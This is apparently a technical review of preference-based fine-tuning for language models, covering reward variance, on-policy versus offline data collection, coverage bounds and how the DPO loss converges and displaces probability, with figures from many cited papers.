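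A reward model's variance also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from one policy to another. The reward model with the lowest score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in the reward it assigned, but not the largest gains in true reward.

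*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a similar limit on how much a more accurate reward helps. It trained Qwen3-1.7B with a judge whose probabilities tracked the true accuracy of the policy's answers about twice as closely as an ordinary judge's did. Only part of this improvement carried over to the policy, because both judges gave almost no usable signal for some groups of responses.

### Supervised fine-tuning first

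Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can help by making better responses likely. Its gradient doesn't vanish when the policy's own responses all score alike, because the target response comes from a person. For a simplified linear model, Razin and colleagues prove that the time reinforcement learning needs to make the correct answer the most likely one grows at least as fast as 1 / (reward variance), while the time supervised training needs grows only with the logarithm of that quantity.

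On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning alone reached a reward of 0.10, while supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reached 0.54. The researchers also tried higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures (which make the policy's choices more random) and a bonus for varied outputs, but none of these beat the default settings. Randomness makes the policy try different texts, but very few possible texts are good answers.

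Training that began with a short supervised stage, using 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual steps, reached 96% of the final reward that followed a full one. This suggests that developers with a small budget for written answers could spend it on prompts where the model's responses are all equally bad. However, the models were small and none of the rewards came from human feedback. Most RLHF runs already start with supervised fine-tuning, so the result is more an explanation of why that stage matters than a new way to make training more efficient.

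### Fitting the reward model to the policy

Another remedy is to train the reward model on comparisons between responses generated by the current policy. In the Pythia experiment, going from 0% to 100% on-policy pairs doubled the reward variance and raised accuracy on the policy's responses by 7 points, but lowered accuracy on other models' responses by 13 points. With 75% on-policy pairs, the variance was nearly the same as with 100%, and accuracy on other models' responses fell by only 3 points. However, on-policy pairs need new labels and go out of date as the policy changes.

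Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, try to avoid new labels by reusing old ones. They suspect that reward models trained on large mixed datasets average over many sources and give a weaker signal. Their method pauses training from time to time:

1. The current policy answers the prompts in an existing set of labelled pairs.
2. A separate network measures how similar in style each answer is to the preferred and the rejected response.
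3. The method keeps 2,000 pairs in which at least one response closely resembles the policy's own.
4. The reward model trains on those pairs, and policy training resumes.

They tested four ways of choosing the pairs on GPT-2 medium, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. After two rounds, the policies beat one trained with 2,000 random pairs in 53% to 59% of comparisons. Against a policy trained with 75,000 random pairs, two of them won 55% of the time and the other two won 41%. Each round of policy training took about 1.5 hours on one GPU, compared with 56 hours for the policy trained with 75,000 pairs.

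The method saves compute but not labels, because it has to search about 75,000 labelled pairs to find the 2,000 it selects. The evidence is also thin, with one small model and two rounds. Krishna and Sahoo didn't measure reward variance, so the gains could have come from better accuracy on the policy's responses rather than from higher variance.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's internal states into the reward model and trains a small component to use them, so that the scores can adapt as the policy changes. According to the paper, retraining the whole reward model after every round takes too many resources.

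Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, update the reward model continuously without any new labels. Their method, SAVE, adds a second output to the reward model, which predicts the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of responses, and the reward model scores them.
2. SAVE subtracts the predicted average from each score and ignores responses that come out close to zero. The threshold is strict at first and loosens during training.
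3. If a prompt still has responses on both sides of the average, an update pushes the high scores further above it and the low scores further below it.
4. The second output learns to match the new average.
5. The updated reward model scores the same responses again, and the policy trains on the result.

Average accuracy on six reward-model benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. The policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 51.7% to 54.2%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, rose from 30.2% to 33.9%.

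Step 3 tends to widen the spread of scores, which should raise reward variance. But the reward model is trained on its own judgments, so SAVE adds no new evidence about what people want. If the reward model scores long answers too highly, the update could strengthen that bias. The gains in accuracy suggest that its judgments were right often enough to help on average, although 1.3 points is a small improvement.

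### Skipping prompts whose responses score alike

If a prompt gives almost no gradient, developers can use their compute on other prompts. *MMR1* (2025) proves a counterpart to Razin and colleagues' limit, showing that for the basic policy gradient, the expected improvement from an update on a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. The paper uses this result to choose prompts with high reward variance.

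Most work on this idea uses mathematics problems with pass-or-fail scores. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the reward variance is p(1 − p), and the probability that all k responses in a group get the same score is p^k + (1 − p)^k. When they do, GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero. *DAPO* (2025) discards prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong, and generates responses to more prompts until the batch is full. It reached the same performance faster than training without this filter.

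Any claim that training is faster should also count the responses that were generated and then discarded. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that if each response succeeds with probability p, the expected number of responses needed to see both a success and a failure is 1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1, where p(1 − p) is the reward variance.

| Success rate | Reward variance | Chance that 8 responses all score alike | Expected responses until both outcomes appear |
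|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% | 3 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 43% | 10 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 92% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 99% | 1,000 |

It adds that published results for this kind of filtering usually count only the steps that update the model. The number of sampling steps is normally a multiple of that, for example five times as many.

Some newer methods try to avoid generating the useless responses at all. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) predicts how hard each prompt is for the policy and keeps those of intermediate difficulty. *Where Groups Split* (2026) predicts which prompts will produce mixed results, and outperformed uniform prompt selection on mathematics and logic tasks with models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) instead samples responses in stages and stops once one is correct.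 If they all fail, it replaces one with a correct response from earlier in training, if one is available.

Reward models seldom give two responses the same score, so developers who want to skip prompts whose responses score alike would need to choose a minimum spread. Some of the spread in the remaining prompts would still be reward model error, which a filter can't separate from real differences in quality. The policy also gets no training on the skipped prompts. That doesn't matter if all the responses are good, but prompts with only bad responses are the ones on which the policy most needs to improve.

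### Why rescaling the rewards doesn't help

Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't fix the problem, even though it multiplies the reward variance by 100. The gradients for A, B and C each grow by a factor of 10, so C's logit still starts rising 310 times more slowly than B's. The sampling noise also grows by a factor of 10, so estimating the right direction from a batch of responses is no more reliable than before. Without a KL penalty, rescaling is equivalent to raising the learning rate. With one, it also has the effect of dividing beta by 10, which changes the target policy. Razin and colleagues tried rescaling in preliminary experiments and found that it didn't alter their results.

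GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's group of rewards, so it would push the model strongly from A towards B even in the example where B scores only 0.01 more. This helps if the small difference is real, but the reward model's errors may well be larger than 0.01.

Common reward models for image generation give very similar scores to different pictures made from the same prompt. According to *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026), dividing by such a small spread in scores causes tiny, spurious differences to drive most of the model's updates, and the scores keep rising while the pictures get worse.

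On-policy labels can increase the spread in a better way, by providing new evidence about which of the likely responses people prefer. Razin and colleagues also suggest training reward models to leave larger margins between responses, but they consider the best way to raise reward variance an open question.

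## Good responses the model rarely writes

A reward model can learn to separate good responses from bad ones only if the labels include the good ones. In the example with three responses, the reference model writes C, by far the best, once in 10,000 tries. If developers sample pairs from the reference model for people to label, C appears in about one pair in 5,000, so 20,000 labeled pairs would include it about four times. Measuring C's advantage over A to within 0.1 takes about 2,200 comparisons. The developers would therefore need about 11 million labeled pairs, nearly all of which would compare A with A or A with B.

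### Coverage

Coverage describes how well the sampled responses represent those the best policy would give. The simplest measure is a ratio:

coverage number = largest value, over all responses y, of optimal(y | x) / (probability of sampling y)

The number is 1 if the samples come from the optimal policy, and it grows as the samples represent that policy less well. For samples from the reference model in the example, C has the largest ratio. That ratio is about 240 at beta = 0.5, where the optimal policy gives C 2.4% of the probability, and about 10,000 at beta = 0.1, where C gets nearly all of it. With a weaker KL penalty, the same data therefore represent the optimal policy less well.

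Collecting data offline fixes its coverage, because C appears in one in 5,000 comparisons however many labels are added from the same source. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in a simplified model where training on one response doesn't affect the others, DPO never updates a response that is absent from the data.

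Real language models generalise, so a response can become more likely even if it is absent from the training data. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three equally likely responses and two features. Response 1 has only the first feature, response 3 has only the second, and response 2 has half of each. Suppose the data compare only responses 1 and 2, and labelers prefer 2. Training then raises the weight of the second feature and lowers that of the first. If each weight changes by 1, the three probabilities become 9%, 24% and 67%. Response 3 gains the most, although it never appears in the data. If it is the best response, DPO has extrapolated correctly, but the data contain no label that could confirm this.

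Probability that the loss doesn't constrain can also go to bad responses. The DPO loss depends on the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's, not on their sum. Suppose the reference model writes only two responses, and the optimal policy gives them 60% and 40%. A policy that gives them 30% and 20% has the same loss, and the other 50% can go to any other text. Song and colleagues prove that offline DPO therefore needs global coverage, meaning the data must represent every policy that training could produce. RLHF computes the KL penalty on the policy's own responses, so it penalises stray text as soon as the policy starts to write it. If the reward model's scores are bounded, RLHF needs only local coverage, of policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model. But its reward model still learns from the offline labels, so RLHF can't learn how good C is if those labels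 contain almost no information about it.

### How each round improves the next

A different team, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyses a version of DPO that collects new data in every round:

1. The current policy writes two responses to each prompt in a new batch.
2. Labelers choose the better response in each pair.
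3. The developers fit a new policy to this batch with the DPO loss, still using the original reference model.
4. The new policy writes the next batch.

Suppose beta is 0.5 and each round uses 50,000 pairs for the example prompt. C appears in only about 10 pairs in the first round, enough for a very rough estimate of its reward, say 2 instead of 3. The fitted policy then writes C 33 times as often as the reference model does, so the next round has far more comparisons with C.

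| Round | How often the policy writes C | Pairs that include C | Standard error of C's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 10 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.33% | 330 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2.4% | 2,300 | 0.08 |

If the developers had bought all 150,000 labels offline, C would have appeared in 30 pairs and the standard error would have been about 0.8. Reducing it to 0.08 would have taken about 15 million labels.

The first batch has to be large enough for this to work. With 5,000 pairs, C would appear once on average and not at all in more than a third of batches. If it appeared once and lost by bad luck, training would make it even rarer.

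Kim and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Write cov for the coverage number of the reference model, epsilon for the acceptable distance between the learned policy's parameters and the optimal ones, and R for the largest distance there could be at the start. They define cov by how much the responses' features vary, which gives a number no larger than the ratio above and sometimes much smaller. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the number of labels needed is

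offline: at least cov / epsilon²

on-policy: the larger of R² / epsilon² and cov × ln(R / epsilon)

The squared error after a round is roughly proportional to the coverage number (cov) of the policy that wrote the data, divided by the number of labels. In offline training, cov never changes, so halving the error always takes four times as many labels. In on-policy training, cov falls as the policy approaches the optimum, so each round of about cov labels reduces the error by a constant factor, and about ln(R / epsilon) rounds are enough. Once coverage is good, the number of labels still needed is the usual statistical one, R² / epsilon².

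With cov = 10,000 and R = 10, the formulas give:

| Acceptable error (epsilon) | Offline labels | On-policy labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 23,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 46,000 |
| 0.01 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

On-policy training saves no labels if a rough answer is good enough, because both methods first need about 10,000 labels to learn anything about the rare responses. At an error of 0.1, on-policy training needs about 22 times fewer labels. The reduction can't exceed a factor of cov / R², which is 100 here, because both label counts grow as 1 / epsilon² at high precision.

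Batches of equal size also waste labels. If the coverage number falls fast enough as the policy improves, the batches can shrink after the first round, with one large batch at the end for precision. At an error of 0.1, this would reduce the total from 46,000 labels to roughly 20,000.

### What the proof assumes

The result depends on several conditions:

- Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If another model does the labeling, the policy converges to that model's preferences.
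- The policy is a linear softmax, which multiplies the reference probability by the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features. The optimal policy must also have this form.
- Every batch is larger than a threshold proportional to cov, and every round finds the exact minimum of the DPO loss.
- The optimal policy's responses vary in every feature, and the coverage number grows regularly with distance from the optimum.
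- Beta is around 1/R, which keeps the range of rewards bounded. Otherwise the exponential factors from the flat part of the sigmoid return.

The constants that the formulas leave out are also large. If beta × R = 1, the bound on the error after one round includes a factor of about 2,800, before counting the number of features. The figures in the table therefore show how the two sample requirements grow, but they are not suitable for estimating how many labels a project needs. The offline figure is also a worst case that assumes a reference model chosen to be as unhelpful as possible.

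### Reaching the optimum in two rounds

Kim and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't depend on the coverage number. In each round, half of the data comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution. The developers compute this distribution before training using G-optimal design, a method from experimental statistics that makes the least certain prediction as certain as possible. In the example, if each response has its own feature, the design samples A, B and C equally often, so collecting data on C no longer depends on the policy's one-in-10,000 chance of writing it.

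In the first round, the fixed half ensures that the resulting policy has good coverage. In the second round, that policy's own responses reduce the remaining error. For a model with d features, the method needs about d × R² / epsilon² labels and two rounds, no matter how rarely the reference model writes the best responses.

The design is hard to compute for a language model because it requires features for every possible response and a separate optimisation for every prompt. It could also call for responses that no available model can readily produce. Kim and colleagues don't include the design in their experiments.

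### Learning from reward differences

A label reports only who won, while a reward model gives the size of the difference. Reward distillation trains the policy to match that difference directly. In one version, the loss for responses A and B is

(beta × log[pi(A) / ref(A)] − beta × log[pi(B) / ref(B)] − [score of A − score of B])²

Another version, preference distillation, turns the score difference into a probability and uses it as a soft label. A difference of 3 becomes a 95% probability that A wins, whereas an ordinary label records only a win or a loss.

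Removing the randomness from the labels makes learning converge faster. Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough on-policy rounds, the error falls in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs in each round. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes ten times as many pairs instead of a hundred times. The reward model scores these pairs, and the count excludes the labels needed to train it. The policy's error also can't fall below the reward model's. If the reward model wasn't trained on any response like C, its score for C is unreliable, and distillation trains the policy to match that score.

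Repeated rounds can also go wrong if each one measures drift only from the previous policy. REBEL, an established distillation method, does this. Every round multiplies the policy's probabilities by exp(r / beta), so after K rounds the policy is proportional to

ref(y | x) × exp(K × r(x, y) / beta)

This is the same as dividing beta by K. In the example, five rounds at beta = 0.5 lead to the optimum for beta = 0.1 and raise C's share from 2% to 99.9998%. With more rounds, the policy collapses onto the single response with the highest score, which may be a bad response that the reward model overrates.

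As remedies, Kim and colleagues propose either keeping the original reference model in every round or subtracting a multiple of log(current policy / reference) from each score, which removes what the policy has already learned. The online procedure in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality* instead replaces the reference model in every round so that later policies can move towards better responses. Replacing it also weakens the original KL penalty.

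### On-policy rounds in practice

Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on chat prompts, using the reward model ArmoRM for feedback. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the model scored 32.0% before this training. Methods with a fixed dataset made three passes over it, except REBEL, which made five.

| Method | Fixed data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
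|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3% | 39.8% | 43.2% | 45.4% | not run |
| Preference distillation, original reference | 36.5% | 37.9% | 41.4% | 44.0% | not run |
| REBEL | 33.9% | 40.8% | 43.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |
| REBEL with adjusted scores | not run | 39.0% | 42.2% | 42.7% | 44.1% |

DPO on fixed data achieved about 70% of the improvement from three on-policy rounds. The on-policy runs also received new feedback in every round, so the experiment shows that new data works better than repeated passes over old data, but it doesn't measure how many labels on-policy training saves.

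REBEL declined after the third round, as the theory predicts, while the version with adjusted scores kept improving. But the decline was less than 1 percentage point, and REBEL's beta changed during the first three rounds. Distillation's faster rate didn't lead to a better result; ordinary on-policy DPO had the highest win rate.

On Reddit summaries, a policy with 1.4 billion parameters improved greatly over five on-policy rounds of DPO. When trained instead with five passes over the first round's data, the policy levelled off early and got worse after the first pass.

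### Rival explanations for the gap

On-policy training can do better than offline training even without new human labels. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two using the same labels and the same loss, IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between winner and loser towards a fixed target. The offline version trained on the labeled pairs directly. The on-policy version first fitted a preference model to those pairs, then used it to judge the policy's own responses. A model with 11 billion parameters, rather than people, labeled the data and judged the results.

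The tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and chat. On-policy training generally had the higher win rate at a given KL divergence from the starting model, and its best win rate was higher on all four tasks. The difference was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two.

On most tasks, broader coverage seems to explain little of the on-policy version's advantage, even though that version sees many more responses. Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an on-policy run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on them. The new policy saw the same responses and judgments, yet it did little better than ordinary offline training on every task except chat. The theorem on coverage can't account for this because it assumes that each fit finds the exact minimum of the loss, in which case the order of the pairs wouldn't matter. Real training takes small steps, and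 the policy probably learns more from pairs of responses it is currently likely to write.

Coverage does seem to matter in some conditions. When the policy only imitated the winner of each pair, shuffled data worked about as well as on-policy data. As policies grew larger, shuffled data also came closer to on-policy results on two of the three tasks tested. The gap between on-policy data and the original offline data narrowed more slowly.

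Tang and colleagues tested whether the original responses were too poor by generating both responses in every pair with a policy that had finished on-policy training and had a very high win rate. Offline training on these better responses improved the starting model only slightly. The starting model improved more when it wrote at least one response in each pair, which makes the data on-policy at the beginning of training.

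*CroCo* (2026) reports a similar pattern with newer models. DPO on a model's own responses came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings for EuroLLM-9B and 11 of 14 for aya-3B. When EuroLLM-9B trained on aya-3B's responses instead, it gained at most 1.7 points and often gained nothing. The paper attributes the difference to which model wrote the responses, not to their quality. But responses good enough to teach a 3-billion-parameter model may be too weak for one three times the size, so this experiment alone doesn't rule out quality as the cause. Tang and colleagues' test with better responses makes that explanation less likely.

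Offline policies were better than on-policy ones at telling good responses from bad, so a weakness at this task doesn't explain their worse performance. Used as classifiers, offline policies picked the preferred response in 60% to 70% of the original pairs, while on-policy ones were right less than half the time. Among the offline policies, accuracy at this task had little relation to the quality of the text they wrote.

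The gap also persisted on most tasks when the policies learned to imitate preferred responses instead of contrasting them with rejected ones, and it remained with policies of up to 11 billion parameters, so neither the loss nor the size of the policy explains it. All of these tests used T5 models and simulated preferences, so the gap could be larger or smaller with current models and human labelers.

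### Which pairs to sample

On-policy training leaves open how to choose the two responses in a pair. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) studies how this choice affects the number of update steps. Near the optimum, DPO corrects its error on a pair at a speed proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one response beats the other. Errors therefore shrink slowly on pairs where one response almost always wins. Sampling each pair in proportion to 1 / (p(1 − p)) evens out the speeds, and a single step of the right size then removes nearly all of the error.

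If D is the difference in reward, this weight has a convenient form:

1 / (p(1 − p)) = 2 + exp(D) + exp(−D)

The 2 corresponds to pairs drawn uniformly. The other terms correspond to pairs in which one response is drawn with probability proportional to exp(r), so it is likely to be good, and the other with probability proportional to exp(−r), so it is likely to be bad. Since the true reward is unknown, Shi and colleagues estimate it from the policy as beta × log(pi / ref).

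They prove that after T steps, the error is at most 0.588^T with uniform sampling and 0.611^(2^T − 1) with the mixed sampler. Reaching an error below one millionth therefore takes at most 27 steps with uniform sampling and 5 with the mixed sampler. These guarantees assume exact gradients, a separate parameter for every response, and rewards between 0 and 1. With noisy gradients, the mixed sampler is only guaranteed to reduce the error by a roughly constant factor per step, until the error reaches the noise level.

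For language models, Shi and colleagues approximate the mixed sampler by combining the token scores of the policy and the reference model. They compared it with simpler samplers over three rounds of training on two datasets. The table shows how often each trained model beat the reference model on test prompts.

| Who writes the two responses | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model writes both | 73.3% | 79.0% |
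| Current policy writes both | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| Each writes one | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% | 84.4% |

Most of the improvement came from generating the responses with the current policy. The mixed sampler added another 2.4 points on Safe-RLHF. Its 0.9-point lead on Iterative-Prompt is smaller than the variation between training runs. The reward model that labeled the pairs also scored the results, so the comparison measures how highly that model scores each method's responses.

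### Combining old and new data

Developers who already have offline labels can add new responses from the current policy without labeling them. HyPO, a method from Song and colleagues, applies the DPO loss to the old labeled pairs and computes a KL penalty on the new responses. These responses show whether the policy has shifted probability to text that the reference model would rarely write.

On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. These gains required the extra generation but no new labels or reward model. HyPO still fell short of published PPO results on summaries. It keeps the policy away from unfamiliar text but provides no way to determine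 whether a rare response is good.

*Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) combines old labels (the offline data) with new ones. In each round, the policy writes a new pair of responses, labelers judge it, and training uses that pair, earlier pairs and a random sample of the offline data. A bonus, explained in a later section, encourages unfamiliar responses. Even if the offline data include no good responses, they can show how some features affect the reward, so less has to be learned from the new labels.

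In a simplified setting with d features, of which the offline data leave u poorly measured, the number of new labels needed grows with d × u instead of d². If there are 100 features and the offline data cover 90 of them well, d × u is a tenth of d². However, the guarantee also includes a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range. The limits for purely offline and purely online learning that Bose and colleagues compare it with don't include this factor. They tested the method only in a simulation with 500 possible responses. Starting from 500 offline labels, which were too few for a good policy, it came closer to the optimum than purely online methods with the same total number of labels.

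### The price of fresh data

Many people can do offline labeling in parallel. In on-policy training, each round can't begin until the policy has trained on the labels from the previous one. The 46,000 labels in the earlier calculation would take about five rounds, or ten weeks if each round took two weeks. Every round also needs new responses, and generating them is already the slowest part of RLHF. Bose and colleagues list frequent human feedback, real-time model updates and continuous deployment among the drawbacks of learning online.

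Kim et al., Tang et al. and Shi et al. all avoided the wait for human labels by using a model as the labeler. That makes each round cheap, but the policy then learns the labeler's mistakes along with its preferences. Their experiments don't measure how many human labels on-policy training would save, although a later section covers a tenfold saving that researchers at Google DeepMind reported.

The data can be somewhat out of date. When Tang and colleagues shuffled their on-policy data by increasing amounts, performance held steady at first and then dropped sharply. Developers can therefore collect labels in moderately large batches instead of after every update.

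When generation is very expensive, developers may settle for a single round of data from their own model. *OffSeeker* (2026) does this for a research agent. The fine-tuned model attempts each task several times, and the developers pair its two best attempts with its two worst. Filtering leaves about 21,000 pairs for DPO, with no further interaction during training. The data are on-policy at the start and become outdated as the agent improves.

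More rounds don't help if the model never produces the good response. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, concludes that online preference training mostly reshapes what a model already does and is limited by what the model produces. If C's probability were one in a billion instead of one in 10,000, no first batch of practical size would contain it, and the developers would have to write it themselves, get it from another model, or make the policy explore.

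## How the DPO loss converges

Even when a dataset contains good responses, DPO has to learn from them in a limited number of update steps. Its gradient is largest for pairs that the policy ranks wrongly and shrinks as the policy learns to rank them correctly, so the loss falls ever more slowly. But a lower loss doesn't always mean a better model, and minimizing the loss fully can ruin the model.

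### The gradient

For a labelled pair, define the margin as

m = log[pi(winner) / ref(winner)] − log[pi(loser) / ref(loser)]

The DPO loss is then −log sigmoid(beta × m), and its gradient follows in three steps:

1. The slope of −log sigmoid(z) with respect to z is −sigmoid(−z).
2. Here z = beta × m. The reference model doesn't change during training, so the gradient of z is beta × (gradient of log pi(winner) − gradient of log pi(loser)).
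3. Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, in the direction

beta × sigmoid(−beta × m) × (gradient of log pi(winner) − gradient of log pi(loser))

The last factor makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely. The factor sigmoid(−beta × m) is the pair's weight, which depends on how well the policy already separates the two responses. At beta = 0.1:

| Margin | Weight | Loss |
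|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.88 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5. At a margin of 50, a pair's weight is about 1/75 of its initial value. If the rest of the gradient stayed the same size, raising the margin from 20 to 50 would take 17 times as long as raising it from 0 to 20.

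This weighting focuses training on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) compares DPO with a method whose weight is p(1 − p), where p is the policy's implied probability that the preferred response wins. That weight is close to zero when the policy is badly wrong as well as when it is confidently right, and DPO converged faster. However, DPO's weighting can't distinguish a mislabelled pair from one that the policy hasn't learned yet, so mislabelled pairs can make up a growing share of the gradient as correctly labelled ones lose their weight.

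### A loss with no minimum

Suppose labelers compare responses A and B many times, and A wins 95% of the time. The average loss is lowest when sigmoid(beta × m) = 0.95, where m is the margin in favor of A. At beta = 0.1, this margin is about 30. Beyond that, the loss on the 5% of labels that favor B grows faster than the loss on the others shrinks.

Most datasets have only one label per pair, so there is no opposing label to raise the loss as the pair's margin m grows. The loss −log sigmoid(beta × m) is above zero at every finite margin and keeps falling as m increases. If the policy can rank every pair correctly, it can always lower the loss by widening the margins, so no finite margins minimize it. Contradictory labels, or a model too small to fit all the pairs, can create a minimum at finite margins.

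When the loss has no minimum, beta no longer determines where training should end. At any beta, the loss approaches zero only as the margin goes to infinity. The winner's probability can't exceed 1, so the margin can grow without limit only if the loser's probability goes to zero, however good the loser is. In practice, the result depends on when developers stop training and on the step size.

### Where the probability goes

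The DPO loss can fall even while both responses become less likely, as long as the losing response's probability falls faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the winning response's probability.

Suppose a model places three answers on a single scale of negativity, with "Never" at 2, "No" at 1 and "Yes" at −1. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" makes its output less negative. A shift of k in that direction multiplies each answer's probability by exp(−k × position) before normalisation. The margin between "No" and "Never" is then k.

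| Margin | Loss at beta = 0.1 | "No" (winner) | "Never" (loser) | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.644 | 65% | 4.5% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.598 | 23% | 0.6% | 77% |
| 3 | 0.554 | 4% | 0.04% | 96% |

The loss improves in every row, but the model ends up giving the opposite answer. Real models represent each token with thousands of numbers instead of one, but the mechanism is the same. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token answers, the tokens that gain most are those whose vectors point in the direction of the winner's vector minus the loser's. When the winner and loser are similar, the subtraction cancels what they share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the winner's meaning.

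In one set of experiments, models were trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but this was harmless because most of the gains went to variants such as "yes".

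The part of the update that lowers the losing answer also raises every other answer's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely answer gains the most. Researchers call this the squeezing effect. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes it as draining probability from every response except the one the model is most confident in.

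Displacement also occurs in larger runs. *ACPO* (2026) reports that when vision-language models were trained with DPO, the winner's implied reward rose briefly and then declined to about +2, while the loser's fell to −25. The winner was still more likely than at the start, but more than 90% of the margin came from the fall in the loser's reward.

### When displacement does harm

Displacement is often harmless in ordinary chat training, since DPO usually still improves the model. It is riskier when few responses are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links displacement to findings that DPO tends to reduce performance in mathematics and reasoning, where most alternatives to a correct answer are wrong.

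Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. The models wrote the responses themselves, and for more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. Training lowered the loss but moved probability away from refusals. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

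To find the pairs responsible, the researchers add up the model's internal states over the tokens of each response and calculate

score = (winner's sum) · (loser's sum) − (length of winner's sum)²

where the dot product measures how far the two sums point the same way. On groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a higher score always went with a larger fall in the winners' probability, whereas counting the edits between the two texts predicted almost nothing. Keeping only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length, raised the refusal rate above its starting level. This method needs only one pass over the data, but the developers must already have paid for the labels it discards.

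Another remedy is to add a supervised fine-tuning term, which directly rewards the model for giving the winner a high probability. In the refusal experiment, this term prevented the drop in the winner's probability, but filtering raised refusals more. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also finds that such a term largely prevents the drop, although the model still lost ability on tasks outside the training target.

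Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, change the penalty instead. They show that the DPO loss also follows from a flawed objective that penalises drift only on responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the optimum of that objective cuts every response in the dataset to at most 37% of its reference probability. Their loss, SquaredPO, replaces beta for each response with

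beta × ref(y | x) / pi(y | x)

Under SquaredPO, a response's beta doubles when its probability halves. For a rejected response to contribute 20 to the margin, its probability has to fall to two billionths of its reference value under DPO, but only to about 11% under SquaredPO. On Reddit summaries with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed competitively with DPO overall.

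### Training until the loss converges

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, tested what happens when developers train until the loss stops falling. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared three losses. One was DPO. Another was SimPO, which has no reference model and which Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, write as

SimPO loss = −log sigmoid(beta × average log-probability per token of winner − beta × average log-probability per token of loser − gamma)

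where gamma is a fixed lead that the winner should have. The third, TGDPO, is a version of DPO that gives each token its own beta. It multiplies beta by 1 + alpha × g for tokens in the winner and by 1 − alpha × g for tokens in the loser. Here g is the same kind of token reward that RTO takes from a model already trained with DPO.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, usual settings | AlpacaEval 2, converged | Arena-Hard, usual settings | Arena-Hard, converged |
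|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.6% | – | 21.4% | – |
| DPO | 41.7% | 30.7% | 30.4% | 17.9% |
| SimPO | 39.8% | 4.6% | 28.7% | 2.4% |
| TGDPO | 43.9% | 43.9% | 34.3% | 34.3% |

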